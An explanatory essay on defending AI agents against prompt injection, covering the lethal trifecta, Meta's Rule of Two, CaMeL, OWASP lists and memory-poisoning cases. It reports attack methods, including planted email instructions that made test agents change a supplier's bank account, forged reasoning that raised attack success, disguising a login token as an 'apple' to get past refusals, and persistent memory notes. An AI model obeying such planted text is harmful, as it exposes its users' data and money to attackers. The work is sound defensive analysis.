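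Krohn also misattributed the name on his podcast, describing the trifecta as something The Economist had "recently dubbed". This small error sends curious listeners to the newspaper instead of the original definition. Willison had chosen the name hoping that such people would find his definition.

Some people also objected to the word "lethal". On a forum about the risks of advanced AI, one reader wrote that stolen data doesn't kill anyone and found it disturbing that the author seemed never to have considered more serious dangers. Another replied, with help from ChatGPT, that security specialists use the word loosely for an action that badly compromises a system, and the first reader accepted this. The word exaggerates the harm of most leaks, though a leaked address can be deadly for someone hiding from a stalker. The exaggeration doesn't mislead anyone about how the attack works, so it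 is a smaller fault than the one in "prompt injection".

These examples are too few to measure how much the term's meaning has drifted. They also probably overstate how well people understand it, because people who write definitions are more likely than most to have looked the term up. Those who heard it in a meeting and guessed its meaning have left no record.

HiddenLayer's *The Lethal Trifecta and How to Defend Against It* makes the most consequential change. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, credits Willison but extends his warning from data theft to unauthorized messages and "downstream operations". Planted text can cause all of these, but removing one of the trifecta's three elements reliably prevents only the theft. A developer who learned the wider version might block an agent's internet access and conclude that the agent was safe, even though it could still delete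 the company's files on a stranger's instructions.

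## Meta's Rule of Two and its critics, October and November 2025

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, covers damage such as deleted files as well as data theft. It names Willison's trifecta and Chromium's Rule of 2 for browser code as inspirations.

### At most two of three

The rule concerns three properties that an agent may have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
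- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering a system, for example by overwriting a file or booking a hotel. Meta wrote that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A session lasts as long as the agent works from the same accumulated text, called its context window, and a new session starts with a fresh one.

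Some jobs need all three properties in one session. For these, Meta says the agent must not work on its own. A person has to approve what it does, or the developer has to provide "another reliable means of validation".

An agent may also exchange one property for another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to internal systems (A and C), then permanently loses the ability to communicate and gains access to those systems (A and B). The switch has to be one-way because anything the agent read on the web is still in its context window. If a developer turned communication back on, an instruction planted in a web page could make the agent send out internal data. A programmer discussing the GitHub attack in May had proposed nearly the same safeguard.

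### Three versions of Email-Bot

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spammer could email it instructions to collect and forward the user's private messages. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

Without A, Email-Bot reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spammer's text never reaches the model. Without B, it has no access to sensitive data or systems, perhaps because it runs in a test environment, so a successful attack does no significant harm. Without C, it reads all mail but can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

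The version without B is safe but can't help anyone manage an inbox. The version without A could be useful if the developer can tell which mail to trust. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of comments on a security weblog, calls making that distinction the big problem, because spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox. An attacker can also take over a friend's account.

Businesses have the same difficulty with their own records. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter asked whether a company's customer database counts as trusted. Willison replied that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted, including form entries. The commenter pointed out that this would make any customer database that has ever stored an email untrusted, even though it is often the source a business trusts most.

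The remaining version, without C, most resembles a real email assistant. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) had examined a very similar assistant in June, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They thought that checking drafts would be a small burden on a desktop computer and a much larger one by voice. Even a vigilant user could miss stolen data that the model had hidden in a draft with invisible characters. Limiting the recipients also leaves a gap. If the assistant may write freely to colleagues, a planted instruction can't make it send secrets to an outsider, but can make it ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

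Meta gives three more examples, all hypothetical:

- **A travel assistant (A and B)** asks a person to confirm every booking or payment and opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself.
- **A web research assistant (A and C)** uses a browser in a sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts.
- **A coding agent inside a company (B and C)** reads only material whose authorship passes a filter, and people review anything the filter has wrongly excluded.

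mbgsec doubted that the authorship filter would work, since most changes to code carry no signature to prove who made them. The same comments praised the travel assistant, because Meta had restricted what its tools may do instead of removing them. That is a sensible design, but it means that the travel assistant still communicates with the outside world. Meta counts it as having two properties because it has restricted the third enough. The number in the rule looks exact, but a developer has to judge when a restriction is tight enough for a property to stop counting.

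### Where the rule and the trifecta differ

Willison's third condition is external communication. Meta's C also includes changes of state, and its B includes sensitive systems as well as private data. Both tests therefore cover data theft, but only Meta's covers other damage.

| What the agent combines | Under the lethal trifecta | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the three properties | No data theft | Allowed |
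| Untrusted input and private data (A, B) | No way to send the data out | Allowed |
| Untrusted input and external communication, with nothing sensitive (A, C) | Nothing to steal | Allowed |
| Untrusted input and state changes in a sandbox (A, C) | Outside its scope | Allowed |
| Private data and the power to act, with trusted input only (B, C) | No way for an attacker to give instructions | Allowed |
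| Untrusted input, private data and external communication (A, B, C) | An attacker can steal data | Only with supervision, or split between sessions |
| Untrusted input, a sensitive system and the power to change it, but no external communication (A, B, C) | Outside its scope | Only with supervision, or split between sessions |

The last row is Meta's main addition. An agent that reads support tickets from strangers and can delete customer records belongs in that row, even if it cannot send anything out.

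### Willison's objection

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule two days after Meta published it. The trifecta had been his most successful way of explaining prompt injection to developers, and he thought adding "change state" filled its one gap.

Willison then noticed a flaw and updated his post to describe it. Meta had illustrated the rule with three overlapping circles and labeled the areas where only two overlapped "safe". One of those areas combined untrusted input with the ability to change state. Willison objected that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data or private systems. Meta could make an exception for the pair, but then the rule would no longer be simple.

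Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the rule, answered him on Hacker News. He explained that B includes access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" to its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox, for example. Meta also replaced "safe" in the diagram with "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reading answers most of the objection. An agent that can delete a company's files has access to a sensitive system, so it has property B as well as C. If it also reads untrusted text, it has all three properties and needs supervision. The combination that worried Willison, A and C without B, then includes only agents that can change unimportant things.

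This makes the rule sounder but harder to apply. B and C are no longer independent, because an agent that can change something important always has B as well. A developer first has to decide which systems matter, and the rule gives no criteria for that. B is also easy to misread as covering only private data. Even Willison, who had been explaining prompt injection for three years, read it more narrowly than Meta intended.

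Ayzenberg's definition also concerns harm to the agent's own user. An agent with A and C but not B could still send spam to thousands of strangers if someone took it over, and Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not address. Planted text can still get an agent without C to give its user false information, which Meta treats as a less serious consequence. A Hacker News commenter was more concerned, because a false answer can persuade a person to do the damage, and Willison agreed that the problem was real.

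### Memory and teams of agents

The rule applies to one session at a time, but many agents keep notes between sessions. mbgsec asked whether "change state" includes these notes. If planted text gets into them, a new session that reads them starts with untrusted text. Another commenter on Hacker News proposed taint tracking, in which software marks anything an agent writes as untrusted if the agent has read untrusted text. The mark stays with the data in later sessions. Meta's post does not discuss this.

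Text can also pass between agents. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. Only the email agent could read suppliers' messages, and it had no access to private records or the bank. The other four could see private information and take actions. Each agent obeyed the Rule of Two by itself, but the team as a whole did not, because the agents passed text to one another as part of their work.

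Alhindi tested the team with an email from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. No money was misdirected, because the invoices had already been approved with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

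Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and Alhindi tried only one malicious email, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. But the gap in the rule doesn't depend on those rates, because a developer who checks agents one at a time can approve every member of a team that is unsafe as a whole.

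### Approval and false confidence

When an agent needs all three properties, Meta relies mainly on people to approve its actions. One Hacker News commenter thought that most of the value of these agents comes from having all three. The commenter expected an overloaded reviewer to approve everything, which would be "essentially the 3rd circle with extra steps". Another suggested that the reviewer would be there mainly to give the company an employee to fire. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, wrote that human approval moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails".

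Meta concedes much of this. It notes that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also expects problems with agents that run in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta gives no figures for how often people approve such requests without reading them, so readers can't judge from its post how much protection approval adds.

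A commenter with experience of security discussions in companies feared that managers would use the rule as a reason to ignore established practice. The commenter wrote that one sentence the leadership likes is sometimes enough, especially if it saves money. Ayzenberg replied that the authors meant the rule as a minimum bar and that the word "safe" had not made this clear.

Meta's post had a limitations section from the start. The rule does not deal with agents' own mistakes, invented facts or excessive privileges, and Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege, the old principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. In a second experiment, Alhindi measured how much that principle can add. He tested an agent on simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks and gave it only the functions each task needed. Attacks succeeded in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 48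 per cent when the agent had every function. Every attack that still worked used a function the task required, and about half used the one for sending money. An agent that has to pay a bill needs permission to make payments, and that permission does not limit who receives them.

Fewer people will probably read the limitations section than see the diagram or hear the name. A manager who hears only "Rule of Two" could reasonably conclude that an agent with any two of the three properties is safe.

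### Twelve defences under attack

This inconvenience is worthwhile only if Meta is right that nobody can reliably detect or refuse prompt injection. The best test of that premise had appeared three weeks earlier in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The fourteen researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

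The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested with a fixed collection of known attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr's team argued that developers learn little from such tests, because a real attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. The team's automated attackers therefore worked in a loop, proposing a text, scoring the result and using the score to improve the next attempt. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and, according to Willison, a prize fund of $20,000.

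| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 tested) | Extra instructions or markers remind the model what to obey | 0–28% | 95–99% |
| Training (3) | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 5–62% | 96–100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate program looks for suspicious text | 0–26% | 71–94% |
| Secret checks (2) | A hidden test reveals whether planted text has affected the model | 0% | 80–89% |

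On a selection of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

The filters failed partly because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one layer among several.

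One of the four filters was Meta's Prompt Guard, which adaptive attacks beat 94 per cent of the time. Meta recommends it in the same post as a complement to the Rule of Two, and is also researching "oversight agents" that might one day approve actions in place of a person. Developers can reasonably use such a filter as an additional layer, but on this evidence Prompt Guard would not qualify as the reliable validation that Meta's rule requires.

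The test was deliberately severe. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and against the filters they could see how confident the filter was, which an outsider normally can't. A Hacker News commenter objected that in many everyday uses the attacker has to move first, by planting a text on the web without knowing which system will read it. In the commenter's view, the attacker gains the advantage when the same system runs repeatedly, as an automated order-taker at a drive-through does. The objection is fair for a private system that runs once, but an attacker targeting a popular email assistant can open an account and practise on it. Attackers also didn't always need to know how the defence worked. Against one of the secret checks, the automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without that knowledge and 95 per cent with it.

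Two of the twelve defences dealt only with jailbreaking, and the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the figures do not show which defence is best. They support Meta's premise, at least for the models and defences of 2025, but they are not evidence that the Rule of Two works, because Nasr's team did not test it or any other limit on what an agent may do. Willison concluded that the results made a strong case for the rule as the best practical advice available to developers who have no reliable defence. This is a weaker claim than saying that the rule stops attacks.

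### CaMeL and the design patterns

Researchers had already designed agents that could keep all three properties under closer control. The best known is Google DeepMind's CaMeL. *The Attacker Moves Second* has fourteen authors, five of whom also worked on CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

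CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but never the email, and writes a short program to fetch the email, find the address in it, and send the reminder. The second model extracts the address from the email but has no tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and records where each value came from. The record shows only that the address came from an email, which a stranger might have written. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies a policy, which might allow known addresses and require the user's approval for others.

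An instruction planted in the email can still fool the second model into returning the attacker's address, but it can't add a step to the program, because the first model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. Willison had proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but his design didn't record where values came from. CaMeL's policy can catch an attack that the DeepMind researchers pointed out in his design, in which an attacker uses a false address to redirect a document.

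Under the Rule of Two, Email-Bot would have to give up a property or ask for supervision, whereas CaMeL can let an assistant read strangers' mail, use private files and send messages, and interrupt only when a policy forbids sending a particular value to its destination. Willison called CaMeL the first remedy he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. Its designers did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write the policies and update them, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting them all, which is the weakness critics found in Meta's rule.

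CaMeL also needs more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on a typical task with GPT-4o it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. In *AgentSys* (2026), total token use rose from 0.82 million to 6.09 million. CaMeL stopped every attack in that test but completed only 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Over 17 tasks, output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, mostly because the first model had to write long plans for everything that might appear on the screen. The defended agent could make up to five attempts at each task, which may account for some of the increase.

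Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *CapLite*, testing 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, 17 of them on a single model. But agents completed only 24.9 per cent of harmless tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4 per cent without a defence. The models often failed to write a program that would run, and one model failed in 68 per cent of cases.

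These figures probably make CaMeL look worse than it would in a well-made product. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, *AgentSys* and *CapLite* each present a rival defence, and small models are bad at the programming CaMeL requires. In one model family Xu and colleagues tested, the share of unusable programs fell from 22.9 per cent to 3.3 per cent as the models became larger. The leading models of late 2026 are far better programmers than any of these models, so they may fail fewer tasks with CaMeL, but it would still use extra tokens and require work to write policies.

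Beurer-Kellner and his co-authors, who came from companies and universities including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, took a less ambitious approach. They doubted that anyone could make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they asked what narrower agents could do. They described six ways to apply the principle that Willison had recommended, that untrusted input must never trigger a harmful action, though some of the six do so only partly:

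- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the agent settles its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no.
- **Dual LLM:** one model has tools and another reads untrusted text, as in Willison's 2023 proposal.
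- **Code, then execute:** the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** the software removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original request, before the model writes its answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that making an email assistant plan its steps in advance would reduce its usefulness only slightly, because the order of the steps rarely depends on what an email contains. It would also prevent planted text from adding a step. But if the user asks for a reply to the attacker's email, the attacker's text can still influence what the reply says and cause it to include private information from other messages. In a design with two models, the model that drafts the reply can be manipulated in the same way. The paper describes such weaknesses and the effect on usefulness for each design, across ten kinds of application.

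### Why the slogan travels further

A product team can apply the Rule of Two in a meeting, before writing any code. The design patterns require the team to read descriptions of six patterns and work out which one suits its product. CaMeL requires an interpreter and a set of policies, and the team may have to explain to customers why the assistant now completes fewer tasks.

The name also helps. mbgsec found it "more down to earth than Lethal Trifecta" and liked its connection with Chromium. Security engineers who already knew Chromium's rule had little new to learn. A Hacker News commenter asked what Meta's rule added to the trifecta combined with taint tracking, and Willison answered that it was a step forward "purely as a communication tool".

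CaMeL did well among researchers, and by November 2026 several teams had measured it or built on it (see the figures above). It did less for ordinary users. Willison noted in June 2025 that neither CaMeL nor the design patterns help people who combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages them to do. These people could at least apply the Rule of Two, provided they knew what each of their tools can read and change.

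Meta proposed that software could count how many of the three properties an agent has. Each tool would declare which properties it brings, and the program running the agent could then allow an action, block it or ask for approval. Chromium's rule works because reviewers can refuse code that breaks it. Meta's post describes no such reviewers for agents, and the nearest equivalent would be software that checks the tools' declarations.

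## Objections to the SQL comparison, and rival descriptions, from December 2025

Meta's rule and CaMeL limit the damage a deceived model can do, because nobody had found an equivalent of the parameterised query that would prevent the deception. In his essay of 8 December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous" and thought it encouraged people to expect such an equivalent.

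### A fix that may never come

David C writes that in SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows (a kind of memory error), a program treats an attacker's data as an instruction, as seems to happen in prompt injection. In the first three, though, the computer handles data and instructions differently, even if a careless programmer has blurred the two, and a good fix enforces the difference. Parameterised queries do this for databases. For memory errors, David C gives the example of ARM processors that tag memory according to its purpose and enforce the tags.

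A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no distinction between instructions and data to enforce. Developers can train a model to put instructions ahead of data, mark which text is data, or add a detector that looks for attacks. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder. But they all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, so he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

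Someone who expects a complete fix may also buy a product that claims to be one. David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword a request. He wants the people responsible for a system to accept that some risk will remain. If they can't, a language model may be unsuitable for that system.

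### The inherently confusable deputy

David C instead suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, by making it keep track of whose authority it is using. David C adds "inherently" because nobody can rely on a language model to do this.

A developer who thinks this way assumes that hostile text will reach the model and asks what the model could then do. David C advises developers to plan as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. He therefore puts most weight on deterministic controls that restrict the system's actions. He also recommends logging tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning. In its 2026 list for language models, OWASP similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually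 get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

David C also endorses a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and a user named Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email may then use only the tools its owner would let the stranger use.

The rule David C endorses is stricter than Meta's, which allows an unsupervised agent to read a stranger's email and the user's private files in one session if it can't send or change anything. Under the stricter rule, the agent would lose access to the files when it opened the email, because the stranger has no right to see them.

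The rule works well for a shop's customer service agent. Customers may see their own orders, so an agent that reads a customer's complaint can still look up that customer's order, but not anyone else's. The rule works badly for a personal email assistant, which often has to search old mail to answer a new message. It also requires the software to know who wrote each piece of text. If several people wrote it, the one with the fewest rights presumably sets the limit.

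### Whether the comparison misled anyone

Willison compared the two attacks because they have the same cause. He did not claim that the same fix would work for both, and within days he warned that he knew of no reliable fix for prompt injection. He and David C therefore disagree about very little, and the rule David C recommends comes partly from Willison.

David C objects to what other people infer from the comparison, and his evidence is his own conversations with security professionals. He doesn't identify a product that leaked because its developers had expected a fix like the one for SQL injection. He also uses the comparison himself to warn that a wave of breaches may follow as companies build language models into their applications, as happened when SQL became a core part of many websites before most of them had dealt with the flaw. This argument, one of the better ones in the essay,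 depends on the resemblance between the two attacks.

A month later, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), including the security writer Schneier, objected in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the comparison makes prompt injection sound too limited. They argue that SQL injection mostly affects a database, while prompt injection can do anything the application has permission to do, including opening a smart window or spending money. The contrast is real but overstated, because SQL injection can also let an attacker run code as the database server, as David C points out.

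Brodt and colleagues also blame the comparison for the belief that a sufficiently accurate classifier could solve prompt injection. David C. worries about a different mistake. Someone who took the SQL comparison seriously would look for a way to separate instructions from data, and would distrust classifiers because cleaning the input was never a complete defence for databases. People who trust classifiers probably got the idea elsewhere, such as from spam filters or the companies that sell classifiers.

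### Whether a model can tell who is speaking

David C's argument is about how language models work, but training might still teach a model to keep its sources apart. Experiments can test whether it has. The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that a text's style matters more than its label.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage with its own label. The researchers took a conversation about gardening and used their classifiers to measure how strongly one model registered the reasoning as its own. The score was 85 per cent with the correct labels, 83 per cent with no labels, and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's. The researchers also labelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In the four models tested, the messages still scored 76 to 88 per cent as a user's words and at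 most 20 per cent as a tool's.

An attacker can exploit this by imitating the model's reasoning. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone succeeded 26 per cent of the time on one model and at most 2 per cent on the others. When the researchers added forged reasoning in favour of the upload, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. In a separate test with forbidden requests, absurd excuses, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones, at 60 per cent against 63 per cent.

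Imitation was not always necessary. The researchers wrote 212 framings for a planted instruction, and about a quarter of them simply stated that the text came from the user. The 5 per cent of framings that the model registered most strongly as a user's words were all from this group.

The results support David C's view that labels and training have not made models reliable at identifying who is speaking. They also show that training helps, since ordinary planted instructions mostly failed. The role measurements cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so larger models may do better.

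Ye and colleagues are less pessimistic than David C about the long run. They see a fault in how today's models represent the source of a text, and ask how better design and training might separate sources cleanly. If that succeeds, prompt injection will have a defence closer to the parameterised query. Until then, they argue, a model trained on more and more attacks may learn to treat anything that sounds like reasoning as suspect, and it would then have to treat its own reasoning the same way.

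### Longer descriptions

Other specialists thought that the name "prompt injection" covered too much, and wrote longer descriptions. OWASP published one the day after David C's essay. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announced ten risks:

- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- flaws in the supply chain
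- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and representatives of bodies including the European Commission reviewed the result. The announcement gives a named incident for six of the ten categories, and two of these incidents show how hard it is to categorize attacks. In both, a stranger's text made an agent reveal private data, but OWASP filed EchoLeak under goal hijacking and the GitHub attack of May 2025 under supply chain. A developer who responded to the GitHub case by checking suppliers more carefully would still be exposed to the same attack, because it worked through GitHub's own official server.

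Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) covered a narrower subject in much more detail in *MCP-38*. They examined each part of MCP for what an attacker could control, forge or exhaust. Then they dropped every candidate threat for which they found no documented attack, which left 38. One is the rug pull, which they say falls into several of OWASP's agentic categories but fits none precisely.

The 38 threats form five groups, according to the kind of fix they need. One group needs checks on tool descriptions, for example, and another needs proof of a server's identity. The grouping lets engineers start with the threats they can fix. Shen and colleagues also matched each threat to STRIDE, Microsoft's 1999 mnemonic, and to both of OWASP's lists for AI.

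Brodt and colleagues arranged attacks by time. They adapted the "kill chain", a model that defenders use for conventional break-ins, and called the malicious prompts "promptware". An attack can have up to seven stages:

1. Initial access, when the planted text reaches the model
2. Privilege escalation, which they equate with jailbreaking
3. Reconnaissance, when the model looks for what it can reach
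4. Persistence
5. Command and control, when the attacker sends new orders
6. Lateral movement to other programs or users
7. The final action, such as theft

They applied this to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 went through more than three stages, whereas 15 of the 21 from 2025 and 2026 went through at least four. None went through more than five. Attacks have probably become more elaborate, but the researchers chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, and three is a small sample for 2023. They also counted some stages generously. For EchoLeak, they counted Copilot's automatic mixing of the attacker's email with other material as privilege escalation, although this is not jailbreaking in the usual sense.

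Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, published another scheme in November. Most of the team worked at Microsoft's security response centre. They describe an attack by nine yes-or-no properties, which gives 512 possible combinations:

- whether the system trusts the source
- whether the attack comes in several pieces
- whether the user can see the planted text
- whether a person could understand it
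- whether it waits for a condition
- whether it changes what the agent stores for later
- whether it concerns the same topic as the user's task
- whether it changes the agent's actions or only the content
- whether the user's task still gets done

Whether an instruction in a document is an attack can depend on what the user wanted. An instruction to send a report to a certain address is an attack if the user requested a summary, but legitimate if the user told the agent to follow the document's instructions.

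Chang and colleagues used the scheme to examine nine standard benchmarks for defences. Most concentrate on attacks written as visible text in one piece, with no condition and no lasting effect. About 13 per cent of the possible pairs of properties appeared in none of the nine. When they rewrote 40 existing test cases to fill such gaps, they found some successful attacks that the original cases had missed. A low attack rate on a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence about attacks with other properties.

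### One instruction in an agent's memory

These descriptions can all be tested against an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can store notes about a user between conversations. In Chang and colleagues' account, the user asks Copilot to summarize a document about Albert Einstein that contains an attacker's instruction. Copilot writes the summary and asks whether it was helpful. Either answer, yes or no, causes Copilot to store the instruction in its memory. The instruction then influences later conversations that involve the user's secrets.

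| Description | What it draws attention to | What it can miss | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The document can give orders | The order outlasts the conversation | Treat every outside document as hostile |
| Lethal trifecta | The later theft of secrets | Harm other than theft; the link between sessions | Count memory as untrusted content |
| Rule of Two | Theft, and perhaps the writing of the note | The link between sessions | Count memory as untrusted input |
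| Confusable deputy | A stranger's note should carry a stranger's privileges | Who wrote the note, if nobody recorded it | Store the author with each note |
| OWASP's agentic list | Memory poisoning, by name | How the attack reached memory | Work through OWASP's guidelines |
| MCP-38 | Planted text that arrives through a tool | Memory that belongs to the assistant and not to MCP | Isolate what tools return |
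| Kill chain | Persistence, and what it makes possible | Whether the user could have noticed | Add a defence at each stage |
| Nine properties | A delayed effect that changes the agent | The order of events | Test defences on this combination |

The two short tests fail here if a developer applies them to one session at a time, a gap readers had already noticed in Meta's rule. The first session contains a stranger's document but may contain no secrets, and the later one contains secrets but no new text from a stranger, so both sessions would pass. Neither test has a name that would lead a developer to count memory as untrusted.

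The rule David C endorses has a similar weakness. It would give the note only the privileges of whoever wrote the Einstein document, but software can enforce that only if it recorded the author when it saved the note. Chang and colleagues observe that a stored instruction from an untrusted source can later come back as trusted guidance. A defence that tracks sources within a session can miss this even when it works perfectly, so they call for separate controls on what an agent writes to memory and how it later uses it.

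OWASP's agentic list has a separate entry for the problem, with nine guidelines. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida describes checking his side project, a chat agent for health data, against them and finding several gaps. The program saved messages without scanning them, kept old conversations indefinitely and shared one temporary store of results among all sessions. To fix the last two, he proposed deleting conversations after 90 days and adding a session number to each stored result.

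He also learned that his design already stopped attackers from planting text in its records through tool output, because it saved the agent's answers but not the raw output of tools. His proposed scanner was weaker because it looked for fixed phrases, such as a request to ignore previous instructions, which is the method David C warns about. OWASP's entry led Velida to look in the right places, but it didn't ensure that he would choose a good defence.

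Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. Text planted in an old email or document affects the agent only when a search retrieves it, while text planted in the agent's own memory affects every later conversation. They labeled 17 of the 36 cases as persistent, but only six as the second, stronger kind.

Their sequence also shows that stopping an attack at this stage keeps the attacker from sending the agent new orders over time, because something in the agent has to keep looking for them. In an October 2024 demonstration, a researcher planted a note in ChatGPT's memory that made it return to GitHub for fresh instructions. Without the note, it would have stopped checking when the conversation ended. Brodt and colleagues suggest asking the user before the agent saves anything, filtering what it retrieves, or regularly resetting its memory. They also assess the drawbacks of each.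 Resetting gives up much of the benefit of having a memory, and filters need constant updating. A user who has just read a harmless summary of Einstein's life may approve a planted note without much thought.

The nine properties are most useful to someone testing a defence. Some detectors test a suspicious text on a dummy task and watch how the model behaves. An instruction that waits for the user's reply could do nothing during such a test and pass it. The labels "conditional" and "agent modifying" tell a tester to run a second conversation before concluding that the defence works.

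Not every long description covers planted text that persists. *SoK* (2026), an October taxonomy of how attackers construct planted text, excludes persistence from its scope. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers it, with separate headings for an agent's memory and for earlier messages in the same thread. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, reports that OWASP widened its entry on prompt injection in August to include persistence in memory. That edition of the list for language models grew from 46 pages to 122, according to the consultancy Citadelo, so developers have more to read before they find the addition.

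One product did change after researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a Cisco researcher who helps lead OWASP's work on memory poisoning, describes MemoryTrap, a flaw in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. When a user copied a software project and approved the installation of missing packages, the attacker's instructions entered the agent's memory and settings, where they survived restarts and affected other projects. OWASP's entry had given the researcher a category for the flaw, but Anthropic made its change after Cisco reported the flaw and showed it a working attack. It removed users' stored memories from the system prompt, the part of the prompt that the model gives the most authority.

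## How documentation, protocols and product features took up the three-part test, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 several companies removed one of an agent's three dangerous capabilities, or advised their customers to. A few cited Willison, who defined the lethal trifecta on 16 June 2025. Others followed the same reasoning without mentioning him, and may have learned it from him or worked it out for themselves. Some of the safeguards had causes other than the trifecta or Meta's Rule of Two. They either predate the trifecta or began with a report of a particular bug, as Anthropic's change to Claude Code's memory did.

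### Advice in the documentation

Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setup, limited to one project, when researchers demonstrated the theft of access tokens in July 2025. The reason it gave, in a passage that Willison quoted, was to keep the agent from making "unintended changes to your database". The company was guarding against accidents rather than applying the three-part test, but the setting also closed a route for theft.

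The stated reason affects how people use the setting. A developer who thinks it only prevents accidents may see no harm in adding an email tool, which gives the agent a new way to send out whatever it reads. Willison saw enormous risk even in a read-only server and urged Supabase to be much more explicit about prompt injection.

Cursor's makers came closer to the trifecta in August 2025, when they replied to Zenity Labs. The security company had used a support email to plant instructions in Jira, a program for tracking work. The planted text called the login token an "apple" because models often refuse to steal keys. Cursor's makers said that the issue was known and that servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk. They recommended servers with trusted content and told users to review each server before installing it.

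This advice identifies one of Willison's three conditions without using his term. But it would not have helped much against Zenity's attack. A user who reviewed the Jira server would have found nothing wrong with it, because the danger was in an email that a stranger sent later.

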